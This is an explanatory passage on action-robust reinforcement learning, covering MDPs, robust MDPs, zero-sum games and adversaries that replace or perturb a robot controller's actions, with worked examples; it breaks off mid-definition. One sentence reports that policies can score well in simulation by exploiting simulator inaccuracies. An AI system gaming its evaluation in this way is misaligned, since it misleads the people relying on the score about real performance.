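# Action-robust Markov decision processes: training agents against adversaries that replace or perturb their actions

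## Decision processes, two-player games and worst-case models

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose actions that earn more reward over time. In a walking robot, the controller is a policy, a rule that reads the joint angles and speeds and commands a torque from each motor many times a second. The motors do not deliver exactly the torque it commands. An action-robust Markov decision process is a training problem that models this mismatch as an adversary, which changes the policy's chosen action before the robot executes it. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward under the worst interference of a given strength. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined two forms of the problem in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*.

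Motors miss their target because limits on voltage, current and heat cap the torque and how fast it can change, and because the electronics respond late and smooth out fast commands (*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, 2025). *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds that battery voltage drops under load, which lowers the maximum torque. Simulators tend to leave out such effects. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), the simulated joint produces the commanded torque instantly, while the real joint has its own inertia, damping, friction and cogging (a motor's slight unevenness as it turns).

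*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measures this mismatch for one robot leg. A simulation that reproduced the leg's geometry but not its full dynamics had root-mean-square errors, relative to measured torque, of 3.58 newton-metres at the hip and 4.86 at the knee. A fuller model reduced these to 0.90 and 0.61. Both simulations used the same motor parameters, so the improvement came from modelling the linkage rather than the motors, but errors in either have a similar effect in that they make the torque at the joint wrong.

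Policies for legged robots are trained mostly in simulation because the usual algorithms need a great deal of data and an exploring robot can damage itself, as *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) explains. A policy trained only with perfect motors hasn't learned to recover when a torque arrives late or weak, and each small error can move the robot further from the postures it was trained on. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, which makes the score a poor guide to performance on hardware. These problems are harder at high speed, but *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) reports that policies can fail even at low speeds if their training included no model of the actuators.

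### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a control task like this one. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent, meaning the policy in training, observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then pays a reward and moves to a next state s′ at random. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of the next state, whatever happened earlier. In symbols, an MDP consists of

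(S, A, P, r, γ): states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), rewards r(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A policy is

π(a | s): the probability of choosing action a in state s.

A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step and ignores the past. The discounted value of a policy is the total it earns on average from a starting state s, later rewards shrunk accordingly:

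v^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The Q-function gives the same kind of total when the first action is free and the policy takes over afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v^π(s′).

The difficulty in finding the best policy is that an action matters both for the reward it brings now and for the state it leads to. The Bellman equation deals with both at once. It says that the best achievable value v⋆ in a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

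v⋆(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v⋆(s′) ].

The bracket is the Q-function of the best policy, so an agent that knows this function only has to pick the action with the highest value. The equation also gives an algorithm, which starts with any guess for v⋆, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that every round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the one solution. It also proves that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Randomising cannot improve on this policy, since the average value of several actions cannot exceed the value of the best one.

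The same notes give a small example. From a start state, the agent moves to either a good state, which gives reward 1, or a bad state, which gives reward 0, and then returns to the start. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p, and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p. An agent that picks action 1 with probability x therefore reaches the good state with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and its value from the start is that probability times γ/(1 − γ²). If p is known to be 0.7, the agent should always pick action 1.

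### Zero-sum games and the use of randomness

A two-player zero-sum Markov game adds a second decision-maker to the MDP. In every state the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, and both choices affect what follows:

r(s, a, b) and P(s′ | s, a, b): the reward and the transition probabilities under the pair of actions.

The agent maximises the discounted reward and the adversary minimises it. The agent's value is v(π, π̄) when it follows policy π and the adversary follows π̄.

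Matching pennies is a simple game in which a fixed choice fails. Two players each lay down a penny, heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, an opponent who knows this shows tails and wins every time. Always showing tails fails in the same way. Suppose instead that the first player shows heads with probability q. The expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails. The lower of the two is highest at q = ½, where both are 0. Choosing by a fair coin flip therefore guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, and every other policy guarantees less because an opponent can exploit its bias towards heads or tails.

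Pennies also show why it matters who commits first. If the players may only use deterministic choices, the first player gets −1 when committing first and +1 when replying. If both may randomise, the value is 0 in either order. Strong duality is the name for this second situation, in which the order makes no difference:

max_π min_π̄ v(π, π̄) = min_π̄ max_π v(π, π̄).

The left side is what the agent can secure by committing first, the right side what it can secure by replying to a known adversary. The left side can never be larger, because seeing the opponent's policy cannot hurt. Closely tied to this is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

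v(π, π̄⋆) ≤ v(π⋆, π̄⋆) ≤ v(π⋆, π̄) for every π and π̄.

If such a pair exists, the agent can guarantee at least the middle value by committing to π⋆, and the adversary can hold the agent to at most that value by committing to π̄⋆, so the result is the same whichever player commits first. Under suitable conditions, a discounted zero-sum Markov game has strong duality, provided that the player who commits first may randomise. Tessler and colleagues rely on this theorem, which Shapley proved in 1953 and Maitra and Parthasarathy generalised in 1970. Whether deterministic policies are enough depends on the game.

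### Planning for the worst model

The robust MDP applies this game to an agent that does not know its own environment. Instead of a single transition model P there is an uncertainty set U of models that the evidence leaves open, for instance all those whose probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} v(π, P).

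One can read the minimisation as the move of an adversary, often called "nature", who picks the model after seeing the policy. The rewards can be uncertain in the same way.

Suppose that p in the three-state example is either 0 or 1, but it is unknown which. An agent that always picks the same action may end up in the bad state every time. The best stationary policy flips a coin at each step, as in matching pennies, and with γ = 0.9 it earns 2.37 out of a possible 4.74. An agent with memory earns 4.29 by flipping the coin once, inferring p from the state it reaches, and choosing the right action from then on. So the robust problem can require a policy that remembers its history, which an ordinary MDP never does. The advantage of memory disappears if the set also contains every p between 0 and 1. Nature can then choose p = ½, so both actions reach the good state half the time and past transitions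 don't help the agent choose.

Robust MDPs can also be much harder to solve. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. In his construction, only one state gives a reward, and nature chooses transitions along the edges of a graph to keep the agent away from that state for as long as possible. The probabilities of entering any given state must add up to one, so nature's choices in different states depend on each other. Nature can delay the agent up to the theoretical limit exactly when the graph has a tour that visits every state once and returns to its start, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

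Rectangularity removes such ties. A set is rectangular if nature can choose the worst case separately in each state:

U = the product of the sets U_s, one for each state s, where U_s holds the possible transitions out of s.

Nature then decides state by state, as the agent does, which allows a robust Bellman equation. In each state, the agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise the sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and nature chooses from U_s to minimise it. Repeated substitution converges at the same rate as before. Grand-Clément proves that strong duality holds if the set is also closed, bounded and convex (meaning it contains every mixture of its members). A stationary policy is then optimal, though it may have to randomise.

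The drawback is excessive caution, and Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular models are known for it. For example, a robot of unknown mass has the same mass in every posture, but a rectangular set lets nature choose the worst mass for each posture separately. The agent then has to prepare for an impossible robot that is heavy in one posture and light in the next.

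Tessler and colleagues started from two practical difficulties with this theory. First, somebody has to supply the uncertainty set, and it is not clear where it should come from. An engineer may be able to give a range for a vehicle's mass, but tyre pressure, humidity and road conditions also change its behaviour, and turning all of these into a set of transition probabilities is harder. Second, it was unclear whether and how the methods would extend to neural networks, since earlier work covered problems small enough for a table of states and, in some cases, linear approximations. The robust Bellman equation requires a minimisation over transition models in every state, but a network that learns from experience normally has only samples from one environment and no such models to search through.

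### Forces in a simulator

Two years earlier Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had got around both difficulties by experiment. They took from control theory the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, pushes against the direction of motion. So they trained a second network to apply forces at chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and rewarded it for the agent's failures. A limit on the adversary's force replaces the set of possible models. Training alternates, with one policy held still while the other improves, because solving the game exactly at each step would take far too much computation. The agent could adapt to a fixed adversary, and an adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible. Over 50 training runs per task, agents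 trained this way kept more of their reward than ordinarily trained ones when the robot's mass or friction changed. The method sometimes helped without any disturbance too. The best policy for the two-legged "half-cheetah" scored 5,444, against 5,093 with ordinary training, although the best hopper and swimmer policies scored marginally lower. Tessler and colleagues objected that such methods need access to a simulator and control over it, and that no theory guarantees their results.

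Pinto and colleagues also considered an adversary with the same controls as the agent, but passed over it as the naive option. The action-robust MDP uses such an adversary. In the probabilistic form (PR-MDP), the adversary's action has a fixed probability α of replacing the agent's at each step. In the noisy form (NR-MDP), the environment always receives a weighted average of the two actions, with weight α on the adversary's.

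## An adversary that replaces the action with a fixed probability

A PR-MDP is an ordinary MDP with one extra number, the strength α. At each step the environment receives the agent's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b, chosen from the same set, with probability α. Tessler and colleagues compare the replacement to an abrupt disturbance to a robot, such as a sudden push. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds an example from medicine, where a policy recommends a drug but the patient refuses it, forgets it or takes too much.

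The agent's policy π and the adversary's policy π̄ combine into the joint policy, which gives the probability of each executed action:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

Suppose that in some state a car's policy always brakes and the adversary always accelerates. With α = 0.1, the car brakes nine times out of ten. The draw is independent at every step, so the adversary has a 65% chance of replacing at least one action in any ten steps.

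The value of an agent's policy is what it earns against the adversary that hurts it most:

v_α^π(s) = min_π̄ v^{π_mix}(s).

The agent looks for the policy that maximizes this worst-case value. At α = 0 the problem is the original MDP, and at α = 1 the agent's choices have no effect. An adversary with a larger α can imitate one with a smaller α by copying the agent some of the time. For example, an adversary with α = 0.2 that copies the agent half the time produces the same joint policy as one with α = 0.1 that never does. The worst-case value of a fixed policy therefore never rises as α grows, and the policy's value without an adversary is at least as high as its worst-case value.

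### Separating the two choices

To solve the problem, Tessler and colleagues rewrite it as a zero-sum Markov game. The reward and the transition probabilities of the game are averages over the two possible executed actions:

r_α(s, a, b) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b)

P_α(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, b).

In such a game, the value of a state is the value of a one-step contest in which the players also count the discounted value of wherever they end up:

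v(s) = max_π min_π̄ E[ r_α(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P_α(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

Now substitute the two averages and collect the terms that contain a and those that contain b. With the Q-function computed from v, the bracket becomes

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α Q(s, b).

The agent controls only the first term and the adversary only the second, so each can optimise its own term and ignore the other's choice:

v(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_b Q(s, b).

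An equation of this kind, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, is called a backup. The Q in it is the value of an executed action: a takes effect for certain, and interference can resume from the next state onwards. (The corresponding equation in the appendix of Tessler and colleagues omits γ and uses the agent's symbol in the adversary's term, apparently by mistake.)

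In matching pennies, the agent has to randomise because the adversary's best choice depends on the agent's. In a PR-MDP, the payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on the agent's action a and another that depends only on the adversary's action b. Each player's best action is then the same whatever the other does, so knowing the agent's choice gives the adversary no advantage. The payoffs in matching pennies can't be written as such a sum, because the two matching outcomes would need to have the same total as the two mismatched ones, and the totals are 2 and −2.

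Tessler and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends this from one step to the whole problem. It states that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal for the agent, and that strong duality holds even if both players may use only deterministic policies.

Let v⋆ be the solution of the backup. As with the ordinary Bellman equation, there is exactly one, since taking a minimum enlarges errors no more than taking a maximum does. In each state, let a⋆ be an action with the highest Q under v⋆ and b⋆ one with the lowest. If the adversary always plays b⋆, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with the Bellman equation

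v(s) = max_a [ (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α Q(s, b⋆) ].

The function v⋆ satisfies this equation, so no agent policy can achieve more than v⋆ against b⋆. If instead the agent always plays a⋆, the adversary faces an MDP with a minimum in place of the maximum. The solution is again v⋆, so no adversary can reduce the agent's value below v⋆. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and strong duality holds without randomising.

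The proposition assumes finitely many states, a closed and bounded set of actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action. These conditions guarantee that a best and a worst action exist even when actions are continuous quantities such as torques.

Liu and colleagues prove the same result for episodes of a fixed number of steps with a finite set of actions. They work backwards: the value after the last step is zero, which fixes the values one step earlier, and so on to the start. They also give the backup for a policy that need not be optimal. It has the policy's average Q in place of the maximum and keeps the minimum for the adversary:

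v^π(s) = (1 − α) Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a) + α min_b Q^π(s, b).

### Caution about later states

The first term of the backup is just the agent taking the action with the highest Q, as in an ordinary MDP. In a problem that lasts one step, Q is simply the reward, so the robust agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. The adversary may take over, but the damage is the same whichever action the agent chose, and the agent cannot reduce it. Any caution has to come through the values of later states, which the agent can still avoid. Rearranging the backup shows which states lose value:

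v(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − α [ max_a Q(s, a) − min_b Q(s, b) ].

The penalty is α times the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, so it is large in states where a single wrong action is disastrous.

A small example makes this concrete. A robot starts in a state that pays nothing and moves to either a narrow route or a wide one. It then takes one more action, forward or sideways, collects a reward, and the episode ends. There is no discounting. On the narrow route, forward pays 10 and sideways pays −50, because the robot falls off. On the wide route forward pays 8 and sideways pays 6. The agent goes forward on both routes, and the adversary goes sideways. The values of the routes are therefore

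narrow: (1 − α) · 10 + α · (−50) = 10 − 60α

wide: (1 − α) · 8 + α · 6 = 8 − 2α.

These are equal when 58α = 2, or α = 1/29, about 3.4%. Below that the agent takes the narrow route, and above it the wide one. At α = 0.1 the narrow route is worth 4 and the wide route 7.8. The adversary can also interfere with the choice of route, and it picks the narrow one. So the start is worth

0.9 · 7.8 + 0.1 · 4 = 7.42.

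An agent that ignored the adversary would choose the narrow route, earning 10 without interference but only 4 on average at α = 0.1. The robust agent earns 2 less without interference, for a total of 8, but 3.42 more in the worst case. The agents differ only in their choice of route, since both go forward once they are on one.

The example also shows how much reward the agent loses when the designer guesses α wrong. If the designer assumes α = 0.02 and the true strength is 0.1, the agent takes the narrow route and gets 4 instead of 7.42. If the designer assumes 0.1 and the truth is 0.02, the agent gets 7.96 instead of 8.78, so overestimating the adversary loses much less here. This isn't a general rule, because it depends on a narrow route that yields only a little more when all goes well and far less when it doesn't.

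### Random replacement

*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) studies a disturbance that need not be hostile, in which a fixed policy π₀ takes over with probability α. Its main subject is exploration. Many learning algorithms take a uniformly random action with a small probability ε, to discover actions they would otherwise never try, but estimate values as if they always took the best action. Near a cliff, an agent trained this way learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its own exploratory steps then take it over. An agent that accounts for those steps learns to walk further from the cliff.

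Since π₀ is fixed, there is no game to solve. Shani and colleagues fold the replacement into the rewards and transitions, which gives a new MDP that any standard method can solve. Its backup is

v(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α Σ_b π₀(b | s) Q(s, b).

Replacing the minimum with an average is the only change from the PR-MDP. As before, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

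In the two-route example, a uniformly random replacement goes sideways only half the time. The narrow route is then worth 10 − 30α and the wide one 8 − α, so the agent switches to the wide route at α = 2/29, twice the earlier threshold. At α = 0.05, an agent that prepares for random failures still takes the narrow route (8.5 against 7.95), while one that prepares for an adversary takes the wide one (7.9 against 7). If there were more actions and only one were disastrous, the difference would be larger, because a random replacement would rarely pick that action and an adversary always would.

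Shani and colleagues also prove that a policy optimised for one strength does at least as well when the replacement becomes rarer, and strictly better unless π₀ was already optimal. With an adversary, this follows from the copying argument above. A fixed π₀ cannot copy the agent, but in every state the agent's action has a Q at least as high as the average under π₀, so moving probability from π₀ to the agent can only help. The guarantee fails for Gaussian noise added to the action, where Shani and colleagues prove that less noise can make a policy optimised for one noise level perform worse. Suppose there are two good actions with a bad one halfway between them. Under heavy noise it may be best to aim for the middle, but without noise the agent would hit the bad action every time.

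They also bound the cost of replacement. Let L be the most that the agent can lose, from any state, by letting π₀ act once and then playing optimally. Let δ be the largest error in the agent's estimate of the values. The agent's shortfall against the best policy in an undisturbed environment is then at most

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ).

The first term is the loss caused by the replacements, and it is small if a single random action rarely does lasting damage. The second term comes from the agent's errors and shrinks as α grows, because mistaken estimates only matter at the steps the agent controls.

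### Earlier and parallel work

The backup with a maximum and a minimum is older than the PR-MDP. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that Gaskett proposed in 2003 under the name β-pessimistic Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and, after every observed step, moves the entry for the last action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Gaskett's version moves it towards

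r + γ [ (1 − β) max_a Q(s′, a) + β min_a Q(s′, a) ].

If β is replaced with α, the bracket is exactly the PR-MDP backup. The motivation was different, though. García and Fernández present β as a compromise between the optimism of Q-learning and the pessimism of worst-case methods, whereas α is the probability of an event. One of those worst-case methods, Heger's Q̂-learning, only revises its estimates downwards, so a single unlucky outcome can permanently lower a value. Gaskett tested it on a grid with a cliff and random disturbances, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. His own algorithm was just as pessimistic at β = 0.5, although the agent did sometimes reach the goal. This pessimism is unsurprising if β is interpreted as α, because the agent is then planning for an adversary that controls each future step with probability 0.5.

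Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, arrived at the same backup in the year that Tessler and colleagues published theirs. They had systems such as power grids and traffic networks in mind, where an attack or the failure of a few components can destabilise the whole. Like Tessler and colleagues, they treat the weight on the minimum as the probability that an attacker takes control. They acknowledge the similarity to Gaskett's method but make the idea more general. Any number of policies may compete for control, each with its own probability, which may vary from state to state:

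v(s) = Σ_i p(σ_i | s) Σ_a σ_i(a | s) Q(s, a).

Here each σ_i is a policy that may be in control, and one of them is the agent's own. This is the PR-MDP backup if the other policy always takes the worst action, and the backup that Shani and colleagues use if the other policy acts at random.

The agent can learn this way without experiencing any attacks, because it can look up the worst action in its own table of Q-values. Klima and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning, Q(κ), converges to the robust Q-values if the attack probability is fixed, and to the ordinary ones if the probability shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this result doesn't establish how much data convergence requires.

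Klima and colleagues tested the method on two small grids without discounting. In Cliff Walking, each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In Puddle World, one learner controls a robot's vertical movement and another controls its horizontal movement, and stepping into a puddle gives −100. An attack replaces one learner's action at a time. As the assumed attack probability rose, Q(κ) learned longer routes that stayed further from the puddles.

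With attacks on 10% of steps during training, Q(κ) and a related variant did better over the first 100 episodes than the standard algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. Over 100,000 episodes they still beat Q-learning and SARSA, but Klima and colleagues claim only that the two methods did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

Expected SARSA is hard to beat here because it values the next state by averaging over what the agent will actually do, including its exploratory moves. All the algorithms explored on 10% of steps, so Expected SARSA was in effect using the random-replacement backup with α = 0.1. It therefore learned some caution even though it was not designed to resist attacks.

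In another test, the algorithms trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, with Q(κ) set to the true probability each time. In Puddle World, Q(κ) did better than the standard algorithms over the whole range. In Cliff Walking, it was sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, which Klima and colleagues attribute to the small number of safe, short paths on that grid. Even at a probability of 0.001, Q(κ) found a path through Puddle World that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. This follows from the formula, since any positive α favours the route where a wrong action does less harm when two routes are equally long.

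These tests may somewhat favor the standard algorithms. Each attack uses the action with the lowest learned Q-value. For Q(κ), this is the worst possible attack once the algorithm has converged with the right attack probability. Q-learning computes its values as if no further attacks will come, so its lowest-valued action need not be the most damaging one when more attacks follow.

In practice, nobody is likely to know the attack probability exactly. Klima and colleagues therefore also trained Q(κ) for a probability of 0.1 and tested it at a range of other probabilities. It still beat all the standard algorithms in Puddle World. In Cliff Walking, it performed about as well as SARSA, whose results varied widely between runs.

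## An adversary that adds a bounded perturbation to every action

In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary interferes at every step, but only to a limited extent. The environment receives a weighted average of the two actions:

executed action = (1 − α)a + αb.

Here a is the agent's action, b is the adversary's, and the strength α is a mixing weight rather than a probability. Tessler and colleagues compare the perturbation to a constant force on a robot. As in the PR-MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value.

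The environment has to be able to execute the average, so Tessler and colleagues require a convex action set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two actions is also an action. Motor torques between −1 and 1 form such a set, but the settings of a valve that is either open or shut do not, because the valve has no position 10% of the way from one to the other. A PR-MDP can handle the valve because either the agent's action or the adversary's is always executed unchanged.

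Suppose that a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, that α = 0.1, and that the agent chooses 0.5. The agent contributes 0.45 and the adversary adds anything from −0.1 to 0.1, so the executed action lies between 0.35 and 0.55. This range is not centred on 0.5. The reason becomes clear if the executed action is written as

a + α(b − a).

The perturbation is proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. Because −1 is further from 0.5 than 1 is, an adversary with α = 0.1 can lower an action of 0.5 by 0.15 but raise it by only 0.05. The range of possible resulting actions always has width 2α. If the agent chooses 1, the range runs from 0.8 to 1, so the adversary can only weaken the command. On a robot with several motors, the adversary can perturb every motor's command at once, each within its own range.

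Like the PR-MDP, the NR-MDP is a zero-sum Markov game. Its backup is

v(s) = max_π min_b E[ Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ], with a drawn from π(· | s).

In the PR-MDP, the backup averages two Q-values, so each player has a separate term to optimise. In the NR-MDP, the average is inside the Q-function, so the damage b does generally depends on a. The two backups agree if Q is linear in the action. If Q is concave (curved like a hill), the Q-value of the averaged action is at least the average of the two actions' Q-values, so the same pair of actions hurts the agent no more in the NR-MDP than in the PR-MDP. If Q is convex (curved like a valley), the pair hurts the agent at least as much in the NR-MDP.

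### When the agent should randomise

Tessler and colleagues also use a valley-shaped reward to show that the best policy in an NR-MDP may have to be random. Their example has a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The reward is therefore 1 at both extremes and 0 in the middle. Similarly, a driver can avoid a post in the road by steering left or right, but not by going straight. Because there is only one state, the best policy for one step is also the best for any number of steps.

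Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent has to commit to one action. Its best choice is an extreme, say 1. The adversary replies with −1, the executed action is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. In general, the agent gets (1 − 2α)² for α up to 0.5. Beyond that, the adversary can always bring the executed action to 0, so the reward is 0.

Suppose instead that the adversary commits first. The agent replies with 1 to a positive b and with −1 to a negative b, so any nonzero b pushes in the same direction as the agent's action. The adversary therefore does best with b = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.9² = 0.81, or (1 − α)² in general. The agent gets 0.17 more per step by moving second, so strong duality fails when both players may only use deterministic policies.

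The agent can also get 0.81 when it commits first, by tossing a fair coin between −1 and 1. Against any b, its average reward is

½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

A push that lowers the reward when the coin lands on one side raises it by slightly more when the coin lands on the other. For example, b = −1 changes the reward from 0.81 to 0.64 if the agent played 1, but to 1 if the agent played −1. The adversary's best choice is therefore b = 0, so flipping the coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.81. No policy can guarantee more, because the agent never earns more than 0.81 against an adversary that always plays 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin guarantees an expected total of 81, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 64.

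In the published proof, the last term in the average is misprinted as α²b instead of α²b². With the misprinted term, the adversary could get below (1 − α)² by choosing b = −1, so the stated result is right only with the square.

Tessler and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that there is an NR-MDP in which some random policy guarantees more than every deterministic one, and that strong duality need not hold among deterministic policies. Neither problem arises in the PR-MDP. With the same reward and α = 0.1, an agent that always plays 1 earns 0.9 against an adversary that plays 0, whichever of them commits first.

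Proposition 4 shows only that such problems exist. An agent does not need to randomise if Q is concave in the action, because replacing a random choice with the average action never lowers the agent's value, whatever the adversary does. Q is concave, for example, when the value falls more and more steeply on either side of a single best action.

The adversary may still need to randomise in such a problem. Suppose the reward is −x², where x is the executed action, so the agent wants to execute exactly 0. If the agent commits to 0, the adversary moves the executed action by 0.1 and the reward is −0.01. If the adversary commits first to b = 1, the agent chooses −1/9, which makes the executed action and the reward 0. The adversary can limit the agent to −0.01 only by choosing between −1 and 1 at random with equal probability. Strong duality therefore fails among deterministic policies here too,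 though the agent's best policy is deterministic. It holds once both players may randomise, as in other zero-sum Markov games.

### What the adversary sees

Randomizing helps the agent only if the adversary must move before it sees which action the agent has drawn. In the NR-MDP, both players see the state, and the adversary knows the agent's policy. It therefore knows the probability of each action, but not which one the agent has drawn. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats the NR-MDP as a game in which both players move at the same time, and explicitly excludes games in which they take turns.

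Suppose instead that the adversary does see the draw. It then answers 1 with −1 and −1 with 1, and the coin earns 0.64, no more than the best deterministic policy. Randomising never helps against this adversary, because it can find the worst reply to each draw separately, and the average of several worst cases cannot exceed the best of them. The backup becomes

v(s) = max_a min_b Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb),

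and some deterministic policy is optimal. An adversary that sees the draw is only stronger if the agent randomises. If the agent's policy is deterministic, anyone who knows the policy and the state already knows the action.

Whether to assume that the adversary sees the agent's sampled action depends on the disturbance. A gust of wind does not depend on the controller's random numbers, but an attacker who intercepts the command on its way to the motor can read it before changing it. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models such an attacker. Within each time step, the attacker sees the state, the agent's observation, the agent's action and the reward in turn, and may alter each as it appears. The allowed replacements can depend on the agent's action, so the attacker can be limited, for instance, to actions that look similar enough to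 escape notice.

McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then picks the best response. Because the two move in turn, an efficient algorithm can find the best defence among policies that ignore the past, as long as the attacker does not alter what the agent observes. If the attacker can alter observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to find in general.

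The hidden draw also changes how the agent's value depends on α. The adversary cannot copy a draw it does not see, so the copying argument from the PR-MDP fails here, and a larger α can even help a bad policy. Suppose the reward is again −x² and the agent tosses a coin between −1 and 1. Without an adversary it earns −1. At α = 0.1 it earns at least −0.82, whatever b is, because the averaging shrinks the agent's contribution to ±0.9. The value of the best policy still never rises with α, because an agent with more control can use the extra weight to play a fixed action that an adversary with that weight could also have played.

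Kamalaruban and colleagues took Proposition 4 as a reason to change how agents train. They describe it as a proof that deterministic policy-gradient training, which adjusts a deterministic policy in small steps, is strictly suboptimal for the NR-MDP. This is somewhat too strong, since the proposition covers only some NR-MDPs. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that searching only deterministic policies is suboptimal for the NR-MDP, but they trained deterministic networks.

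Kamalaruban and colleagues instead look for an equilibrium between two probability distributions over policies. They add random noise to each training step so that training samples policies from such a distribution rather than settling on a single solution. Unlike a policy that randomizes its action in every state, each sampled policy is deterministic, so an adversary that knew which one the agent was running would again know its actions. They claim that the method makes training more stable, but leave open whether a random equilibrium is a better goal than a deterministic one. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), which studies how to keep drones out of each other's way, trains its NR-MDP policies with the same kind of noise.

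### Cancelling a known perturbation

An agent that knows b can correct for it, as in the example where it played −1/9 to execute 0. The general formula below is a derivation from the definition of the NR-MDP and not one of Tessler and colleagues' theorems. To execute an action x against a known b, the agent solves (1 − α)a + αb = x and chooses

a = (x − αb)/(1 − α).

For example, suppose α = 0.1 and the adversary always plays −1. To execute 0.5, the agent chooses 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667. The motor then receives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, as if there were no adversary.

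The agent's own limits restrict this. Against b = −1, it can execute only actions from −1 to 0.8. If the best policy for the original MDP only uses actions between −0.8 and 0.8, the agent can reproduce it against any deterministic adversary it knows, even one whose action varies from state to state. An adversary can then do damage only if it can respond to the agent's policy or randomise.

The correction becomes an error when the adversary is gone. The agent that learned to choose 0.667 now executes 0.667, a third more than it should. In general the executed action is off by

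α(x − b)/(1 − α).

This matters because designers usually intend to run the policy without the adversary, and Tessler and colleagues evaluate their policies that way. In theory, the adversary would respond to an agent that had learned to cancel its perturbation. In training, however, the adversary's network changes gradually, so the agent may face nearly the same perturbation in a given state for many updates. The agent can then learn a correction specific to that adversary, which doesn't help against other disturbances and lowers performance when the adversary is absent.

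A smaller error remains even against the worst-case adversary. Suppose the reward is highest when the executed action is 0.5 and falls with the square of the distance from 0.5. The agent should centre the adversary's range on 0.5, so it chooses a = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and the executed action lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the adversary, this policy executes 0.556 instead of 0.5. The error arises because an adversary playing 0 still shrinks the agent's action by 10%. To leave the action unchanged, the adversary would have to play the same action as the agent.

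The PR-MDP does not encourage such corrections. Each step executes either the agent's action unchanged or the adversary's action alone, so the agent has nothing to cancel within the step.

### An additive perturbation with its own limit

One can avoid the built-in weakening by adding the perturbation directly to the agent's action. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, define the action-adversarial MDP (AA-MDP) in this way:

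executed action = a + δ, where no component of δ is larger than ε in size.

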